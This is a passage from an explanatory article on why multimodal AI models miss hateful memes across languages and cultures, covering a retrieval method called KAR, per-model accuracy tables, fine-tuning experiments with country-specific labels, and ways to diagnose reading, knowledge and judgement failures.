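As in the retrieval system for Arabic memes, the comparison in the second step uses lists of numbers. An entry's score is its best match with any of the clues:

score(entry) = max over clues r of g(r) · u

Here g(r) is the list for a clue, u is the list for the entry, and the dot multiplies them position by position and adds up the results. The system discards entries that score below 0.5. Because only the best match counts, it can find Zhuge Liang from the caption or from a description of the hat, even if the model guessed the wrong name.

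The table compares KAR with an ordinary web search that skips CultureBase. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's percentages, show how many of the 1,253 memes changed when the model used KAR.

| Model | No search | Ordinary search | KAR | Newly explained | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 60.6% | 63.9% | 132 | 87 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 40.9% | 44.1% | 47.8% | 157 | 71 |
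| Kimi-K2.5 | 37.9% | 41.6% | 45.3% | 160 | 67 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 14.5% | 17.7% | 19.7% | 99 | 33 |

KAR raised the share of complete explanations by 3.6 to 7.4 points. Ordinary search hardly helped Gemini, so much of KAR's benefit comes from finding the right name first. Asking the models to reason step by step without search didn't reliably help.

KAR also made some complete explanations incomplete. All four models covered identity and background better with search results, but they described the picture less fully. Qwen3-VL lost nine points on visible content. Wang, Tu and colleagues suspect that the search results crowd out details of the meme itself. This could be dangerous with hateful memes, where the attack may depend on one small object.

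CultureBase suits this test well because it covers anime and internet memes. A version for Bengali politics would need entries on Bengali politicians, parties and slurs. Even then, searching by name works only when a reference has a name. In the Knin cartoon, searching for the village of Čavoglave would lead to the band Thompson and its wartime song, but a search might miss the tractor because nothing marks it as a reference. The Polish post about curtains would be even harder, since its joke was new and no web page could have explained it.

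### Getting the joke and calling it harmless

Gemini 2.5 Pro missed more than half of the hateful memes in AHA-Memes. To find out why, Kmainasi and colleagues read the reasons it gave in Arabic before each verdict. According to their analysis, Gemini read the dialect correctly, understood the picture and recognised the template, the familiar image that people reuse with new captions. But it described implicit attacks on a sect, a religion or women as humour or satire, and labelled the memes not hateful. Its false alarms were mostly rude jokes in dialect that the annotators had accepted.

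This is the most direct evidence of a failure of judgement, but it is weaker than the MemeBench results. Kmainasi and colleagues don't say how many memes they inspected. Reading a dialect and recognising a template also don't prove that the model knew the local reference. If a sectarian joke depended on an allusion that Gemini didn't recognise, "humour" would be a natural description of the rest. The reasons a model states may also not be what produced its verdict.

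Errors also became more common with longer captions. GPT-5 was wrong on 24% of the memes with 21 to 60 characters of text and 30% of those with more than 120. A model that tends to miss hateful memes will make more mistakes on long captions even if it reads them perfectly, because the hateful memes had longer captions on average (96 characters, compared with 83).

Two fine-tuning experiments support the view that models fail at judgement. When Kmainasi and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on their Arabic memes, they left the part that processes pictures unchanged. Recall still doubled, so the gain can't have come from better processing of pictures. The 3,500 training memes may have taught the model some slurs and common targets, but they can hardly have taught it much about Arab history and politics. It probably learned mostly what the annotators counted as hateful.

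Bui and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment. They fine-tuned five copies of Qwen2-VL 7B on the same memes, using a different country's labels for each copy, and tested them on memes held back from training. Here is how often the untrained model and two of the copies matched the labels:

| Trained on labels from | Match with American labels | Match with Indian labels |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.4% | 62.3% |
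| United States | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| India | 69.5% | 69.4% |

Only the labels differed between the copies, so the copy trained on Indian labels had no extra background to learn from. It still matched Indian verdicts on about ten more of the 300 memes than the copy trained on American labels. For every country, the copy trained on that country's labels matched its verdicts best, although for China the lead was only 0.1 points.

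The effect is modest. Training on American labels alone gave half of the gain on Indian labels, so some of what the model learned about the task applied in both countries. Part of the other half may come from learning how often to flag memes, since Indians called more of them hateful than Americans did.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

A team can check for reading problems by asking the model to transcribe the captions of memes it got wrong. If the transcripts are bad, the team can type out the captions, or extract them with software that reads the script well, and keep the picture in the prompt. This takes little work, but it solves only the reading problem. With typed Hindi captions, GPT-4o still disagreed with the American labels on 29% of the memes.

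If the transcripts are good, the next step is to have local people write a short note on what each meme refers to, without saying whether it is hateful. If the model's verdict changes once it has the note, the model probably lacked that knowledge. This is better evidence than asking the model to explain its verdict, because it tests what the verdict depends on. The remedy is then to use a search system like KAR for names and known slang, and to ask people who know the place about references that no database contains. Translation cannot replace this knowledge, because in the six-language study by Wang and colleagues it often removed the references that needed explaining.

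If the model still classifies the meme as harmless even with the note, more background probably won't help. The team should first check the label, since reasonable people might agree with the model, as with the Chinese meme about the little mouse. If the label is right, the model needs the annotators' definition of hate, labelled local examples or fine-tuning. These also change how readily it flags other memes, so the team has to count false alarms as well as the hateful memes it catches.
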